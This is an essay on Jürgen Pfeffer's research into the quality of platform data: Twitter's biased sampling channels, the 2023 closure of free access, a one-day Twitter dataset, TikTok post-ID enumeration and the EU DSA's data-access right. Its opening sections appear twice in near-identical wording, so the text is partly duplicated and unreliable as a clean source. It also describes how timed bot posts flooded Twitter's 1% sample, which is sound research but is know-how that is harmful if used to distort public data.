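# Jürgen Pfeffer on researchers' access to platform data and the EU Digital Services Act

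## Who is Jürgen Pfeffer, and what does he say about access to platform data?

Jürgen Pfeffer (born 1976) is Professor of Computational Social Science at the Technical University of Munich. Researchers in this field use large datasets and methods from computer science to study societies, and much of Pfeffer's data has come from social media. He studied computer science at the Vienna University of Technology, worked for ten years in consulting and at non-university research institutes, and received a doctorate in business informatics in 2010. He then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was a postdoctoral fellow and later an assistant research professor, and moved to Munich in 2016. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Chair of Computational Social Science* page, a recurring theme throughout his research is a critical look at the data and algorithms that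 scholars use to study society.

That theme has drawn him into a dispute over who may examine what happens on social media. Most posts on Twitter or TikTok are public, but the companies hold the records, and for years researchers who wanted them in bulk relied largely on channels that the companies opened voluntarily. Twitter (now X) closed its free channels in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. By contrast, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that sets duties for online platforms, gives independent researchers a legal right to platform data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes this right as the first of its kind. Pfeffer has spoken directly about the closure of Twitter's free channels, but he has no known statement on Article 40, so his view of it can only be inferred.

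### Posts, reach and exposure

An API (application programming interface) lets a program request data from a platform in bulk. Allem (2023), writing in *Fortune* as Twitter was ending free access, called it a software "middleman" between two applications. A researcher might use one to request every post from last week with a certain hashtag, and receive a file with the texts, authors, times and like counts. The company decides which requests to allow, how many posts to return and what the service costs.

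Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Pfeffer also uses the broader term misinformation, which includes honest mistakes. Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that content gains because a platform's ranking system shows it to more people. Measuring it requires exposure data, which are records of which users saw which content. Outsiders cannot see these records, and Ohme and Seiling count "exposure logs" among the non-public data that platforms hold.

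In a hypothetical example, two accounts, each with 1,000 followers, post the same false claim that polling stations close at noon on the morning of an election. Each post gets 40 likes. The platform shows the first post only to the account's followers, but its ranking system shows the second to the account's followers and 99,000 other people who have never heard of the account. A researcher who downloads every post from that morning sees the same text, hour and number of likes for both, and can't tell that the second reached a hundred times as many people. A public view counter would show the totals, but not whether the viewers were followers or whether any of them lived where the election was taking place.

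So even a perfect list of posts leaves amplification out of sight.

### What he has said, from 2017 to 2026

Pfeffer was discussing disinformation well before Twitter restricted access to its data. In 2017, soon after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first campaign, the German magazine *ÖkologiePolitik* interviewed him for *Die Motivation vieler Fake-News-Anbieter ist wirtschaftlich* ("The motive of many fake-news providers is economic"). He said that people have always lied, but that speed and personalisation had changed. A false story can now spread around the world in minutes. Because people reveal so much about themselves online, advertisers can target ever smaller groups, down to a single person, and disinformation can be tailored in the same way. He also described a financial motive, since a story with millions of readers displays millions of advertisements, which can earn the site's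 owner tens of thousands of euros.

Pfeffer was fairly relaxed about the vote count, since Germans vote with pen and paper. He worried more about influence on voters, and saw a growing amount of targeted disinformation against particular social groups. He added that an opinion many people seem to share online may be the product of skilful manipulation. This was advice to citizens, but it also matters for research, because when each user gets a personal selection of content, what one user sees is a poor guide to what others see.

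Pfeffer addressed the problems with platform data in a public lecture in Vienna on 8 May 2023, three months after the news that Twitter would end free access. In the abstract, published in TU Wien Informatics' *Studying Human Behavior with Data from Social Media Platforms* (2023), he grants that social media data can offer insight into political polarisation and the spread of misinformation. But he objects that the platforms are not transparent about the data they release through APIs, and that these data, on which innumerable research and teaching projects have relied, have problems of representativeness and quality. He then turns to the "strategy shift" that was making access harder, with Twitter, the provider of the most popular APIs, as his example. He promised to discuss the future of the field in a "possible post API world", so in May 2023 he was still treating the end of the APIs as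 a possibility.

A year later, Pfeffer addressed the citizen's side of the question in *De-Generative Democracy*, his slides for a summer school talk. He asks of the flood of online information, "Who filters what?", and notes that moderation algorithms expose people to some content and suppress other content. One slide on the weaknesses of social media research lists "Proprietary algorithms for public data". His complaint is that a company's private procedure can determine which public posts end up in a researcher's file.

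On another slide, Pfeffer raises a doubt that would remain even if platforms disclosed every post. When a social network introduces a "People You May Know" feature, its users begin to form links differently. He asks whether the data then record human behaviour, a change in the interface, or behaviour that the interface changed. He does not answer the question on the slide, but I think it is a warning against treating even complete data as a plain record of what people want or believe.

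## Who is Jürgen Pfeffer, and what does he say about access to platform data?

Jürgen Pfeffer (born 1976) is Professor of Computational Social Science at the Technical University of Munich. Researchers in this field use large datasets and methods from computer science to study societies, and Pfeffer has taken much of his data from social media. He studied computer science at the Vienna University of Technology, worked for ten years in consulting and non-university research institutes, and received a doctorate in business informatics in 2010. He then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a postdoctoral fellow, later became an assistant research professor there, and moved to Munich in 2016. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Chair of Computational Social Science* page, he looks critically throughout his research at the data and algorithms scholars use to study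 society.

That theme has drawn him into a dispute over who may examine what happens on social media. Most posts on Twitter or TikTok are public, but the companies hold the records, and for years researchers who wanted them in bulk relied largely on channels that the companies opened voluntarily. Twitter (now X) closed its free channels in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. The European Union, by contrast, has given independent researchers a legal right to platform data, which Ohme and Seiling (2026) describe in *Finally, Access* as the first of its kind. The right comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that sets duties for online platforms. Pfeffer has spoken directly about Twitter closing its free channels, but he has no known statement on Article 40, so his view of it can only be inferred.

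### Posts, reach and exposure

An API (application programming interface) lets a program request data from a platform in bulk. Allem (2023), writing in *Fortune* as Twitter was ending free access, called it a software "middleman" between two applications. A researcher's program might request every post from last week that contains a certain hashtag and receive a file with each post's text, author, time and number of likes. The company decides which requests to fulfill, how many posts to return and what to charge.

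Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Pfeffer also uses the wider term misinformation, which includes honest mistakes. Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that content gains because a platform's ranking system shows it to more people. Measuring it requires exposure data, which are records of which users saw which content. Outsiders cannot see these records, and Ohme and Seiling count "exposure logs" among the non-public data that platforms hold.

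In a hypothetical example, two accounts, each with 1,000 followers, post the same false claim on the morning of an election, that polling stations close at noon. Each post gets 40 likes. The platform shows the first post only to the account's followers, but its ranking system shows the second to the account's followers and 99,000 other people. A researcher who downloads every post from that morning sees the same text, hour and number of likes for both, and cannot tell that one reached a hundred times as many people as the other. A public view counter would show the totals, but the researcher still would not know whether the viewers were followers who would have seen the post anyway, or whether any of them lived where the election was taking place.

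### What he has said, from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, well before Twitter closed its free channels, the German magazine *ÖkologiePolitik* interviewed Pfeffer about disinformation for *Die Motivation vieler Fake-News-Anbieter ist wirtschaftlich* ("The motive of many fake-news providers is economic"). The Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first campaign were still recent. Pfeffer said that people have always lied, but that a false story can now cross the planet in minutes. He also said that people reveal so much about themselves online that advertisers can target ever smaller groups, down to a single person, and propagandists can tailor disinformation in the same way. Fake news can also be profitable, he said, because a story with millions of readers displays millions of advertisements, which can earn the site's owner tens of thousands of euros.

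Pfeffer was not very worried about the vote count, since Germans vote with pen and paper. He worried more about influence on voters, and saw a growing amount of targeted disinformation against particular social groups. His remarks were advice to citizens, but they also matter for research, because when each user gets a personal selection of content, one user's screen can't reliably show what others see.

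Pfeffer discussed the problems with platform data in a public lecture in Vienna on 8 May 2023, three months after the news that Twitter would end free access. In his abstract, which appears in TU Wien Informatics' *Studying Human Behavior with Data from Social Media Platforms* (2023), he grants that social media data can offer insight into political polarisation and the spread of misinformation. But he objects that the platforms lack transparency, and that the data from their APIs, on which innumerable research and teaching projects have relied, have problems of representativeness and quality. He then turns to the "strategy shift" that was making access harder, with Twitter, the provider of the most popular APIs, as his example. The lecture was to end with the future of the field in a "possible post API world".

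Pfeffer considered the question from the citizen's side in *De-Generative Democracy*, a talk at a 2024 summer school. In his slides, he asks of the flood of online information, "Who filters what?" and notes that moderation algorithms expose people to some content and suppress other content. He also lists "Proprietary algorithms for public data" among the weaknesses of social media research. The phrase sums up his complaint that anyone may read the posts, but a company's private procedure can determine which of them end up in a researcher's dataset.

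On another slide, Pfeffer raises a problem that releasing every post would not solve. He asks whether the data from a social network that has introduced a "People You May Know" feature record human behaviour, a change in the interface, or behaviour that the interface changed. The talk was mainly about AI, as was its closing line that transparency "is not enough", but the line also fits his other thinking about data. He called for forward-looking laws that protect fundamental rights by design, and cited the principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a model. Two of those principles, data minimisation and storage limitation, are hard to reconcile with large research archives of other people's posts, so a right of access would presumably need limits to satisfy him.

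Pfeffer's harshest reported judgement comes from a lecture in Bamberg at LIfBi, an educational research institute known for its long-running National Educational Panel. The institute published its account of the lecture, *When ChatGPT calculates morality*, on 26 May 2025. His key question was "Is this sample good enough?", which echoes the title of a 2013 paper in which he and colleagues tested one of Twitter's samples. In the institute's paraphrase, he concluded that the quality of such data is almost impossible to judge because their origin is often unclear, researchers cannot recognise falsifications, and there is always a risk of targeted manipulation. Research with quality-assured samples therefore remains irreplaceable.

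Those strong words are the institute's wording of what he told an audience of people whose job is to build quality-assured samples. In the same lecture, he presented his own dataset, a full 24 hours of Twitter with more than 375 million tweets, as something that could open new perspectives on human behaviour. This suggests he did not think this kind of research was hopeless.

Pfeffer's widest-ranging statement is *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026), a book he wrote with Matthias Pfeffer and Paul Nemitz. They warn that an alliance of technology companies and authoritarian politicians could bring about an "AI dictatorship". The English edition came out in April 2026, and the German one, *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde*, followed in early summer. Matthias Pfeffer is a journalist who ran the television company FOCUS TV for twenty years. Nemitz is a lawyer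 and was for many years director for fundamental rights at the European Commission, where he was responsible for introducing the General Data Protection Regulation. The book is a political polemic, and its claims are those of all three men. A European political foundation published it with money from the European Parliament.

Pfeffer and two colleagues describe the public sphere as a process in which information comes in, someone sorts and weights it, and public opinion comes out. Newspapers and broadcasters used to do the sorting. On platforms this stage has become largely obscure, and the three ask who filters information, by what criteria, and who decides on the systems that do it. They argue that every moderation algorithm gains a kind of lawmaking power by showing people some content and suppressing the rest, mostly because it makes so many decisions. Both the description of the process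 and the argument about algorithms follow Jürgen Pfeffer's 2024 slides so closely that they can be counted as his own view too. The three also assert that the structure of social networks favours the rapid spread of disinformation. By the standard he set in Bamberg, outsiders would struggle to verify that claim with the data they usually get.

The chapter on universities comes closest to an argument for access. The three recall that in the 2010s, when a doctoral student spent a summer at a technology company, the main question for both the student and the supervising professor was whether they could publish the results afterwards. Now, they write, companies do more and more of their research in secret and bind young scientists to silence with "draconian penalties". As a result, universities can no longer be sure that they have the best understanding of the world, which is a new problem for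 them. The three argue that "we need access to knowledge" to have a democratic say. That passage is about AI research inside companies, and they do not extend the argument to platform data in that chapter, though it would be a small step.

They would also like Europe to have its own social networks. Their example is Eurosky, an initiative building on the open protocol behind Bluesky. They ask for transparent algorithms, automatic translation, journalistic checks on reliability and binding rules against polarisation. They justify the plan on grounds of sovereignty and the quality of public debate. Researchers would probably benefit too, since an open protocol makes it harder for a single company to restrict access to data.

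The three want the EU to enforce its existing laws and then build on them. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Facebook earned about a tenth of its turnover, some 16 billion dollars, from advertisements for scams and prohibited goods, and say that a law alone is not enough. They fear that governments will give enforcement agencies and courts too few resources, and complain that Brussels now weighs every decision to apply its own rules against Trump's likely reaction. They also argue that, even with the DSA and the EU's other digital laws in place, the law on AI needs further development based on fundamental principles. Their general demand for enforcement covers Article 40 of the DSA, but doesn't show whether they think the article is any good.

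### The case in premises

Pfeffer has never set out his position on access as a single argument. Put together from the statements above and from his research, it runs roughly like this:

1. Social media data can teach researchers something about polarisation, misinformation and other social phenomena. He states this in the Vienna abstract.
2. Platforms disclose too little about how they select and produce the data they release. He states this too, in Vienna and again in Bamberg.
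3. Researchers therefore often cannot tell whether a dataset is representative, distorted or manipulated. He stated this in Bamberg, in LIfBi's paraphrase.
4. A company that grants access voluntarily can also end it. He described Twitter doing so; the general rule is inferred.
5. Ranking and moderation systems shape what citizens see, and a democracy needs to know who does the filtering. He stated this alone in 2024 and with his co-authors in 2026.
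6. Companies should not keep knowledge of such consequence to themselves. The three authors state this about AI research. Its application to platform data is inferred.
7. To find out how far a platform pushed a piece of disinformation, researchers need exposure data. This is inferred, from his question about filtering and his remarks on personalisation in 2017.
8. Researchers therefore need access that a company cannot withdraw at will, together with an independent way to check what the company delivers. This conclusion is inferred, and it leans on his practice: he has compared Twitter's samples with fuller data, and has helped to collect near-complete slices of Twitter and TikTok.

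Platform records are hard to replace for studying amplification, although one could take Pfeffer's Bamberg lecture as advice to go back to surveys. A survey cannot recover what a ranking system put in someone's feed, because the person usually does not remember it and never knew why it was there. But if outsiders cannot judge the quality of the data platforms hand over, a legal right to more of it might only produce more doubtful studies. On Pfeffer's reasoning, the value of that right therefore depends on whether anyone outside the company can test the data.

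## Why does he distrust the data that platforms hand over?

Until 2023 researchers could get tweets through several channels. The Firehose streamed every public tweet, but it was expensive and Twitter sold it to only a few customers. Most researchers used the free channels. The filter stream delivered live tweets that matched the keywords, places or accounts a researcher entered. The Sample API took no search terms and delivered about 1% of all public tweets as people posted them. From 2021 academics could also apply for the Academic API, which searched Twitter's archive back to 2006. Pfeffer tested all three free channels and reached quite different verdicts on them.

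Twitter did not publish how it chose the tweets for its free streams, and some users assumed it chose them at random. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011), for example, describes the tweets in the company's feeds as "effectively chosen at random from all tweets".

### What the filter stream left out

Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, compared the filter stream with the Firehose. From 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012, they collected tweets about Syria through both channels with identical settings: hashtags such as #syria and #homs, a rectangle on the map around the country, and the account @SyrianRevo. They got 1,280,344 tweets from the Firehose and 528,592 from the filter stream. On an average day, the filter stream contained 43.5% of the tweets in the Firehose.

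The gap arose because the stream never delivered more than 1% of all the tweets on Twitter at a given moment. A query on an obscure subject could return every matching tweet, while a query on a popular one lost some. Coverage of Syria fell on the days when people tweeted most about it, which are usually the days a researcher cares about.

Losing half the tweets would do limited harm if the loss were random. To find out whether it was, the team picked five days with different coverage and drew 100 random samples from each day's Firehose data, each the size of that day's stream. They compared hashtag rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how far two lists agree on the order of each pair of hashtags. Leaving ties aside, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by all pairs. Ten hashtags make 45 pairs, so two lists that agree on 36 and disagree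 on 9 score 27/45, or 0.6. The random samples scored very high on the top ten hashtags. The stream did not, and its score was sometimes negative, meaning that more pairs disagreed than agreed. On much longer lists, the stream and the random samples scored about equally well.

The team also used a program to sort the words in each dataset into 100 topics. On four of the five days, the random samples produced topics significantly closer to the Firehose's than the stream did. A day of streamed data identified, on average, 53 of the 100 users retweeted by the most people, and about 4 of the top 10. Pooling all 28 days identified 73 of the top 100, but still only 4 of the top 10. The stream was much more complete for tweets with map coordinates, delivering 90% of them because the query specified a geographic rectangle. Outside that rectangle, it delivered 39%.

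The data covered one subject over one month, with the Western holidays in the middle. Morstatter and colleagues wanted more Firehose data to see whether they would get the same result for disasters, protests and elections.

Pfeffer and Derek Ruths, a computer scientist at McGill University, extended the criticism to the whole field in a commentary in *Science* in November 2014. They began with the American election of 1948, when telephone polls missed too many of Harry Truman's supporters and the *Chicago Tribune* wrongly announced his defeat. Pollsters responded by improving their methods, and Pfeffer and Ruths wanted social media researchers to do the same. They listed many biases, including that a platform's users differ from the population and that bots pose as people. The way a platform stores data can also remove evidence of the behaviour a researcher wants to study. For example, Twitter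 linked every retweet to the original tweet, so nobody could tell from the data who had passed a story on to whom. Researchers add their own errors when they try different measures until one works, or publish only their successes.

This commentary has a section headed "Proprietary algorithms for public data", the phrase on Pfeffer's 2024 slide. The two argue there that reliable and reproducible studies will be "difficult, if not impossible" to design while the rules behind the data stay secret and keep changing. They also worry about "embedded researchers", who have special relationships with a company. These researchers can see the platform's inner workings and correct for their effects, but may not be free to tell anyone what they corrected.

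As remedies, they offer an eight-point checklist. Researchers should measure the biases of the platform and of the data they can get, correct for bots and unrepresentative users, repeat a finding on another platform or in another period, and compare new methods with old ones on the same data. The commentary has no new measurements. Researchers can do most of what the checklist recommends without a company's help, but to measure the bias of the available data they need something to compare them with. In *Studying society via social media is not so simple*, published in The Conversation, Pfeffer and Ruths imagine a researcher who hears of the Boston Marathon bombing and starts collecting tweets with the word "Boston". In 2014, such a researcher got whatever the free channel delivered and had no archive to consult afterwards.

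### One per cent by the clock

In *When is it Biased?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) had already proposed checking the filter stream against the Sample API, a benchmark that researchers could afford. They first compared the Sample API with four hours of Firehose tweets about Syria and found that its hashtag rankings looked much like those of truly random samples. They concluded that the Sample API was representative and used it to flag the hours in which the filter stream diverged from it.

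But Twitter selected tweets by their arrival time, not at random, as a 2014 paper by Kergl, Roedler and Seeber helped to uncover. When a tweet reached one of Twitter's servers, the server gave it an ID number that contained the time of arrival to the millisecond. The tweet went into the Sample API if the milliseconds were between 657 and 666, which is ten values out of 1,000, or 1%. A tweet that arrived 5.660 seconds after noon was included, and one that arrived at 5.670 seconds was not. Selected academics had a 10% sample that covered milliseconds 657 to 756. Paying companies had a different 10% sample, made up of every millisecond value with a zero in the middle (000 to 009, 100 to 109 and so on, up to 909).

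People can't time a tweet to the millisecond, so the rule selects tweets sent by hand more or less at random. Software can time tweets much more precisely. *Can One Tamper with the Sample API?* (Morstatter, Dani and colleagues, 2016) showed that bots and spammers could corrupt the sample, and *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) then measured how much a small operation could distort it.

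Shortly before the 2016 American presidential election, Pfeffer's team ran 100 accounts from a single office computer and sent about 21,000 tweets. Of these, 15,207 appeared in Twitter's 1% sample, whereas random sampling would have included about 210. In one run, the sample included 1,222 of 2,000 tweets with the hashtag #trump. An analyst who assumed the sample was random would multiply by 100 and estimate that about 122,000 such tweets had been sent, rather than 2,000. The 1,222 tweets quadrupled the hashtag's apparent activity. Because the team had filled them with cheerful words, a common measure of positive emotion also rose tenfold. Outsiders could thus change what journalists, researchers and political analysts believed the public was saying, without persuading any real users.

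Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter found little sign that anyone had done this on a large scale. Among the 1,000 accounts with the most tweets in the sample over two months, five looked like deliberate cheats, apparently working for clickbait sites. Accidental distortion was probably more common. An account that posts automatically at fixed intervals tends to hit the same part of the second each time. The team built one that tweeted every 42 seconds, and none of its 4,512 tweets reached the sample, although about 45 should have. A similar account that started at the right moment would have had most of its tweets included. Their estimate that 1.3 to 2.2 million such accounts were distorting the sample is shaky because they scaled it up from 11 accounts they had found.

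The experiment also contaminated the data of everyone else using the sample in the last days of an election campaign. The team later deleted its tweets and published their ID numbers so that others could remove them from their data, but anyone following the sample live would have learned about the contamination too late.

Twitter could easily have fixed this by drawing a random number for each tweet on arrival and ignoring the time stamp. BioMed Central's *Twitter’s tampered samples* (2019), a summary of the study for general readers, goes further and calls for transparent sampling methods and closer cooperation with researchers. *Comparing Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users* (2024) criticizes Twitter for still not being transparent about its sampling.

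### A channel that passed

In *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022) tested the Academic API and judged it favorably. They first sent out from ten accounts 3,400 tweets containing a random 42-character string, then searched for the string. The Academic API returned every tweet, both on the same day and 24 hours later. Two versions of the filter stream also caught them all, as one would expect with so few tweets.

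Next the team went back to 20 "online firestorms", waves of outrage from 2011 to 2014, for which Pfeffer still had 165,267 tweets from a 10% sample. The same searches on the Academic API now returned 799,033 tweets but missed 90,908 of the old ones. When the team requested these one by one, Twitter's error messages indicated that nearly all of them had disappeared from the platform or been made private. Only 421 were still public, so the search had missed about 0.6% of the roughly 74,800 old tweets that anyone could still read. Twitter's paid Premium API did worse on the same searches. It returned 774,485 tweets and missed 24,978 that the free Academic API had found, while the Academic API missed only 430 that the Premium API had found.

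An archive search can only find what is still there, however, and tweets vanish fast. The team collected all the tweets from one second of every hour for a day, and looked for them again on each of the next ten days. After 24 hours 6.1% had gone, and after ten days 10.8%. For tweets at least a month old, a second set of data covering five years gave this curve for the share that survives:

f(days) = 0.40 · exp(−0.0017 · days) + 0.46

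It puts the share of tweets still public at about 84% after a month, 68% after a year and 48% after five years. The old firestorm tweets fit this quite well, since about 45% were still public after some ten years.

Deletions matter a great deal for disinformation research because moderators remove some of the posts it studies. When Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account, his tweets and every retweet of them disappeared from the archive. Even a nearly complete copy of what is on the platform today can therefore be a poor record of what people saw in the past. Pfeffer and colleagues warn that researchers who use the archive to study online abuse may end up studying how well Twitter removes it.

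Still, this was praise, and the team also called Twitter "on the right track to becoming a more trustworthy partner". The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, the year Twitter closed the channel.

### Can statistics repair a biased sample?

Pfeffer partly accepts the view that a known bias is a minor problem because statisticians can correct for it. Spice's *Using Social Media For Large Behavioral Studies Is Fast and Cheap*, Carnegie Mellon's announcement of the *Science* commentary, reports that he and Ruths said scientists need to find ways to correct for such biases.

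Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, tested how far incomplete Twitter samples can be corrected. They tracked 25 keywords connected with cyberbullying for two weeks in 2019. A single filter stream caught 52.7% of the matching tweets. By splitting the query among eight streams, they collected almost all of them, about 114 million, and could compare the single stream's sample with this nearly complete set.

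Counts were easy to correct. If each tweet has a 52.7% chance of appearing in the stream, a user who posts once has a 47% chance of being missed, and a user who posts five times has about a 2% chance (0.473 to the fifth power). Reasoning this way, they estimated from the single stream that 26.1% of users were missing, and the true figure was 26.0%. Correcting for timing also improved the rankings. The account WeltRadio ranked 15th in the stream because it tended to tweet at milliseconds when tweets were more likely to be included, and the correction moved it to 50th, its true place.

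Correction works much less well for studying how a story spreads. The complete data contained 99,952 tweets with at least 50 retweets. The stream included 29,577 of these retweet chains, all of them incomplete. The median gap between one retweet and the next was 106 seconds in the stream, compared with 23 in the complete data. For half of the chains, the retweeters in the stream had less than 55% of the combined followers of all the retweeters. Anyone tracing a rumour in such data would underestimate its speed and size. A formula can estimate how many retweets are missing, but it can't identify who sent them.

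The corrections also relied on Twitter's running count of withheld tweets, which the filter stream sent in a message whenever it withheld any. These counts were almost exactly right in 2019, but researchers in 2015 had found them badly wrong. Wu and colleagues trace the difference to a change in how Twitter generated the messages. They could confirm the 2019 counts only because they had built a nearly complete collection themselves and compared half an hour of it with the Firehose.

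Deliberate tampering is even harder to correct for. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter offer statistical tests that identify over-represented accounts, which researchers can then delete. But a test run only on the sample cannot restore accounts that never appeared in it, such as their 42-second bot.

### Checking from outside

Twitter ran a filter stream that misranked the top hashtags, a 1% sample that a few people could flood, and an archive search that missed almost nothing. Researchers could not have learned from Twitter's documentation which of these were reliable, and that is a good argument for testing platform data. It is less obvious that the tests must be independent of the platform, because the most damaging comparison, in 2013, used the Firehose, which was Twitter's own product.

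A disagreement between two data products is informative even if the same company made both, because at least one must be wrong. Agreement proves less, since both may have the same gap. The result also depends on what the test measures. The Sample API passed in 2014 because the team compared hashtag rankings over four hours, which a few badly timed accounts would hardly affect. Researchers exposed the weakness by posting their own tweets, so that they knew exactly how many the API should return. *Think before you collect* (2016) describes a project that used the same method. Its software posted test tweets at regular intervals, and the share that failed to arrive served as a measure of what the collection was missing.

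An old archive that researchers hold themselves is also useful, because the platform can't revise it. But Twitter chose the tweets in Pfeffer's firestorm archive, and the explanations for the missing ones came from Twitter's error messages. Planting tweets with 3,400 random strings showed only that the search worked for such strings. A company that wanted to hide a political topic could still have delivered all of them. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues, 2023) recorded a full day of tweets because researchers had no complete sample to judge bias by. The data came through the Academic API, so confidence in their completeness depends on the 2022 tests. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, including Pfeffer, 2025) recommends double-checking data from TikTok's research API against the platform itself.

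Tests of this kind can break a platform's rules. The 2018 team admitted to violating Twitter's rules on automation, and in 2022 Pfeffer and colleagues said they had violated its terms of service, which forbade users to "probe, scan, or test the vulnerability of any system or network". They argued that this was justified because thousands of people rely on the data, and because more transparency would lead to better research and so benefit Twitter too. They also acknowledged that platforms keep their systems secret partly for security. A ban on probing protects users from people with worse motives, but it also meant that researchers who wanted to run such a test had to either ask the company's permission or break its terms.

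## What was lost when Twitter closed its free access, and what can replace it?

Pfeffer tested Twitter's data through channels that the company was free to close. In February 2023, Twitter emailed researchers that it would end free academic access. Soon after the company announced a fee of $100 a month, one of Pfeffer's co-authors wrote on the blog of GESIS, a German social science institute, that it remained to be seen how much access the fee would buy.

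Researchers had been getting about 10 million tweets a month for free, and some paid access provided less than that. By November 2023, X was selling three tiers of access for between $100 and $42,000 a month, according to *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*, a Reuters story published in Deccan Herald. A former employee told Reuters that the company had urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after Musk's takeover.

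Heiko Paulheim, a professor of data science at Mannheim, and his team planned to study hate speech on Twitter and how well platforms comply with a German law on removing it. Their €158,000 grant, for a project lasting just over three years, would have paid for about four months of the top tier. According to the University of Mannheim's *Research with An X Factor*, the project began in January 2023, and within months the team could no longer get the data it needed to analyse the posts that X deleted. Because Twitter had announced the closure, the researchers downloaded as many tweets as they could beforehand, and then used them to study pro-Russian propaganda.

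Reuters turned to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group with more than 300 members, to find out how many other projects had suffered. In mid-September 2023 the coalition emailed a survey to its members and several academic mailing lists, and 167 researchers answered. They reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 projects moved to other platforms. The total of 104 is the source of the figure "more than 100 studies". Another 47 projects were continuing, some with little prospect of fresh data. Most respondents blamed the API changes for the projects they had cancelled or paused.

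Researchers whose work had been disrupted had more reason to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all Twitter research was affected. The count of 104 is probably too low, because a few mailing lists are unlikely to reach everyone who used the data. Several of the stalled or cancelled projects concerned disinformation, which EU regulators were investigating on X at the time. Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame, whose team tracks information operations linked to China, said they had been "flying blind".

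The closure also made researchers' existing data less useful. Twitter's terms did not let them share full tweets, so they shared lists of tweet IDs. A colleague who wanted to check a study could use the IDs to retrieve the tweets through the API, a process called rehydration. Without affordable API access, an old list of IDs is nearly useless for repeating a study of what people wrote.

### One day of Twitter

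Twitter's Academic API limited each researcher to 10 million tweets a month, so one person would have needed more than three years to download a single day of Twitter. In September 2022, a few weeks before Musk completed his purchase, Pfeffer and some 80 other scholars pooled their access and downloaded a full day's tweets in a day. The collection runs from 15:00 UTC on 20 September to 15:00 the next day. Pfeffer's earlier tests had found the API's data nearly complete.

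People constantly delete tweets, so a slow download would have distorted the result by giving the tweets collected last more time to disappear. The team therefore split the day into 86,400 tasks, each covering one second of tweets, and started each task exactly ten minutes after its tweets were posted. At busy times a task took more than a minute. Because a new one started every second, more than 60 had to run at once, and the team spread them over 80 access tokens, the keys Twitter gave to approved users.

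The researchers chose the ten-minute delay because many tweets disappear almost immediately, when users notice a typo or Twitter enforces its rules. The dataset is "complete" only in the sense that it holds the tweets still public after ten minutes. It lacks a false story that Twitter removed within five minutes, but it includes posts that moderators removed an hour or a month later, which a search of the archive after that would have missed.

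Pfeffer and colleagues counted 374,937,971 tweets from 40,199,195 accounts. Half the tweets were retweets, about a quarter were replies, and a fifth were original posts. The first minute of each hour had on average 15.5% more tweets than the minute before, probably because bots and news outlets post on schedule.

They also report that about 175,000 accounts, or 0.44%, wrote half of all the tweets. That share is probably about nine times too small. By their own breakdown, accounts with between 3 and 11 tweets made up 2.5% of all accounts, or about a million, and wrote 15% of the tweets, or 56 million. But a million accounts with at most 11 tweets each can't have written more than 11 million. The numbers are consistent if the authors accidentally divided by the number of tweets instead of the number of accounts. In that case, about 1.6 million accounts, or 4%, would have written half of the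 tweets, which is still a small minority.

The number of bots on Twitter was debated during the sale. To estimate it, the team ran every account through BotometerLite, which scores how automated an account looks, and nearly 20% scored above 0.5. An earlier study estimated that 9 to 15% of accounts were automated. The two figures are hard to compare because researchers define bots differently and use different detection programs. A collection of tweets also misses accounts that never post and exist only to inflate someone's follower count. Newer accounts looked more like bots, which could mean that bots were multiplying, or only that simple bots don't survive long enough to become old accounts. Pfeffer and colleagues concede that a fair assessment would need Twitter's internal database. They nevertheless worry that Russia's escalation of the war in Ukraine may have caused a spike in bot activity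 in their data, but one day of tweets can't show a spike without another day for comparison.

The team wanted the dataset to serve as a baseline for Twitter before the sale. Researchers can use it to check samples for bias and to estimate how common a topic was on the whole platform. But it covers only one unusual day. Protests had broken out in Iran after the death of Mahsa Amini, and hashtags about them made up 16.6% of all uses of the 500 most popular hashtags, compared with 4.7% for the rest of politics. The baseline was also meant to help measure what changed under Musk, but that would require data from a similar day after the sale, which almost no researchers could collect once free access closed.

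Anyone can download the tweet IDs from GESIS. Each ID contains a time stamp for when the tweet was sent, but not the tweet's text. To work with the text, a researcher has to pay X to retrieve the tweets from their IDs or propose a collaboration to someone on Pfeffer's team. The team welcomes such proposals, but outsiders who don't pay X now depend on its goodwill to check its findings against the tweets.

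### Guessing TikTok's post numbers

The Twitter dataset depended on a generous API, but Steel and colleagues found a way to collect TikTok posts without one. They worked out how TikTok numbers its posts, generated every number that a post from a given hour could have, and requested each one from the website. Other researchers had tried a related method on YouTube as early as 2011.

A TikTok post's ID is 64 binary digits long. The first 32 give the time the post was created, in seconds since the start of 1970. For example, 1,712,768,400 is 5 pm UTC on 10 April 2024, the start of the hour the team chose. The next ten give the millisecond, from 0 to 999. The last 22 seem to record the type of item, a counter, and the machine or data centre that issued the ID. TikTok has not published this scheme, so the team inferred it from the IDs of about 225,000 known posts.

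Twenty-two binary digits allow about 4.2 million combinations, far too many to try for every millisecond. But the known posts used very few of them, and the team ended up with 504 candidates per millisecond. For one hour, that makes:

504 × 1,000 milliseconds × 3,600 seconds = 1,814,400,000 candidates

The address of a TikTok post normally includes the account name, which the team could not know. But any name worked, because TikTok redirects the visitor to the right page if the post number exists. Only 0.8% of the numbers led to a post or to an error message showing that one had once existed. The team sent the requests from a cluster of Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers.

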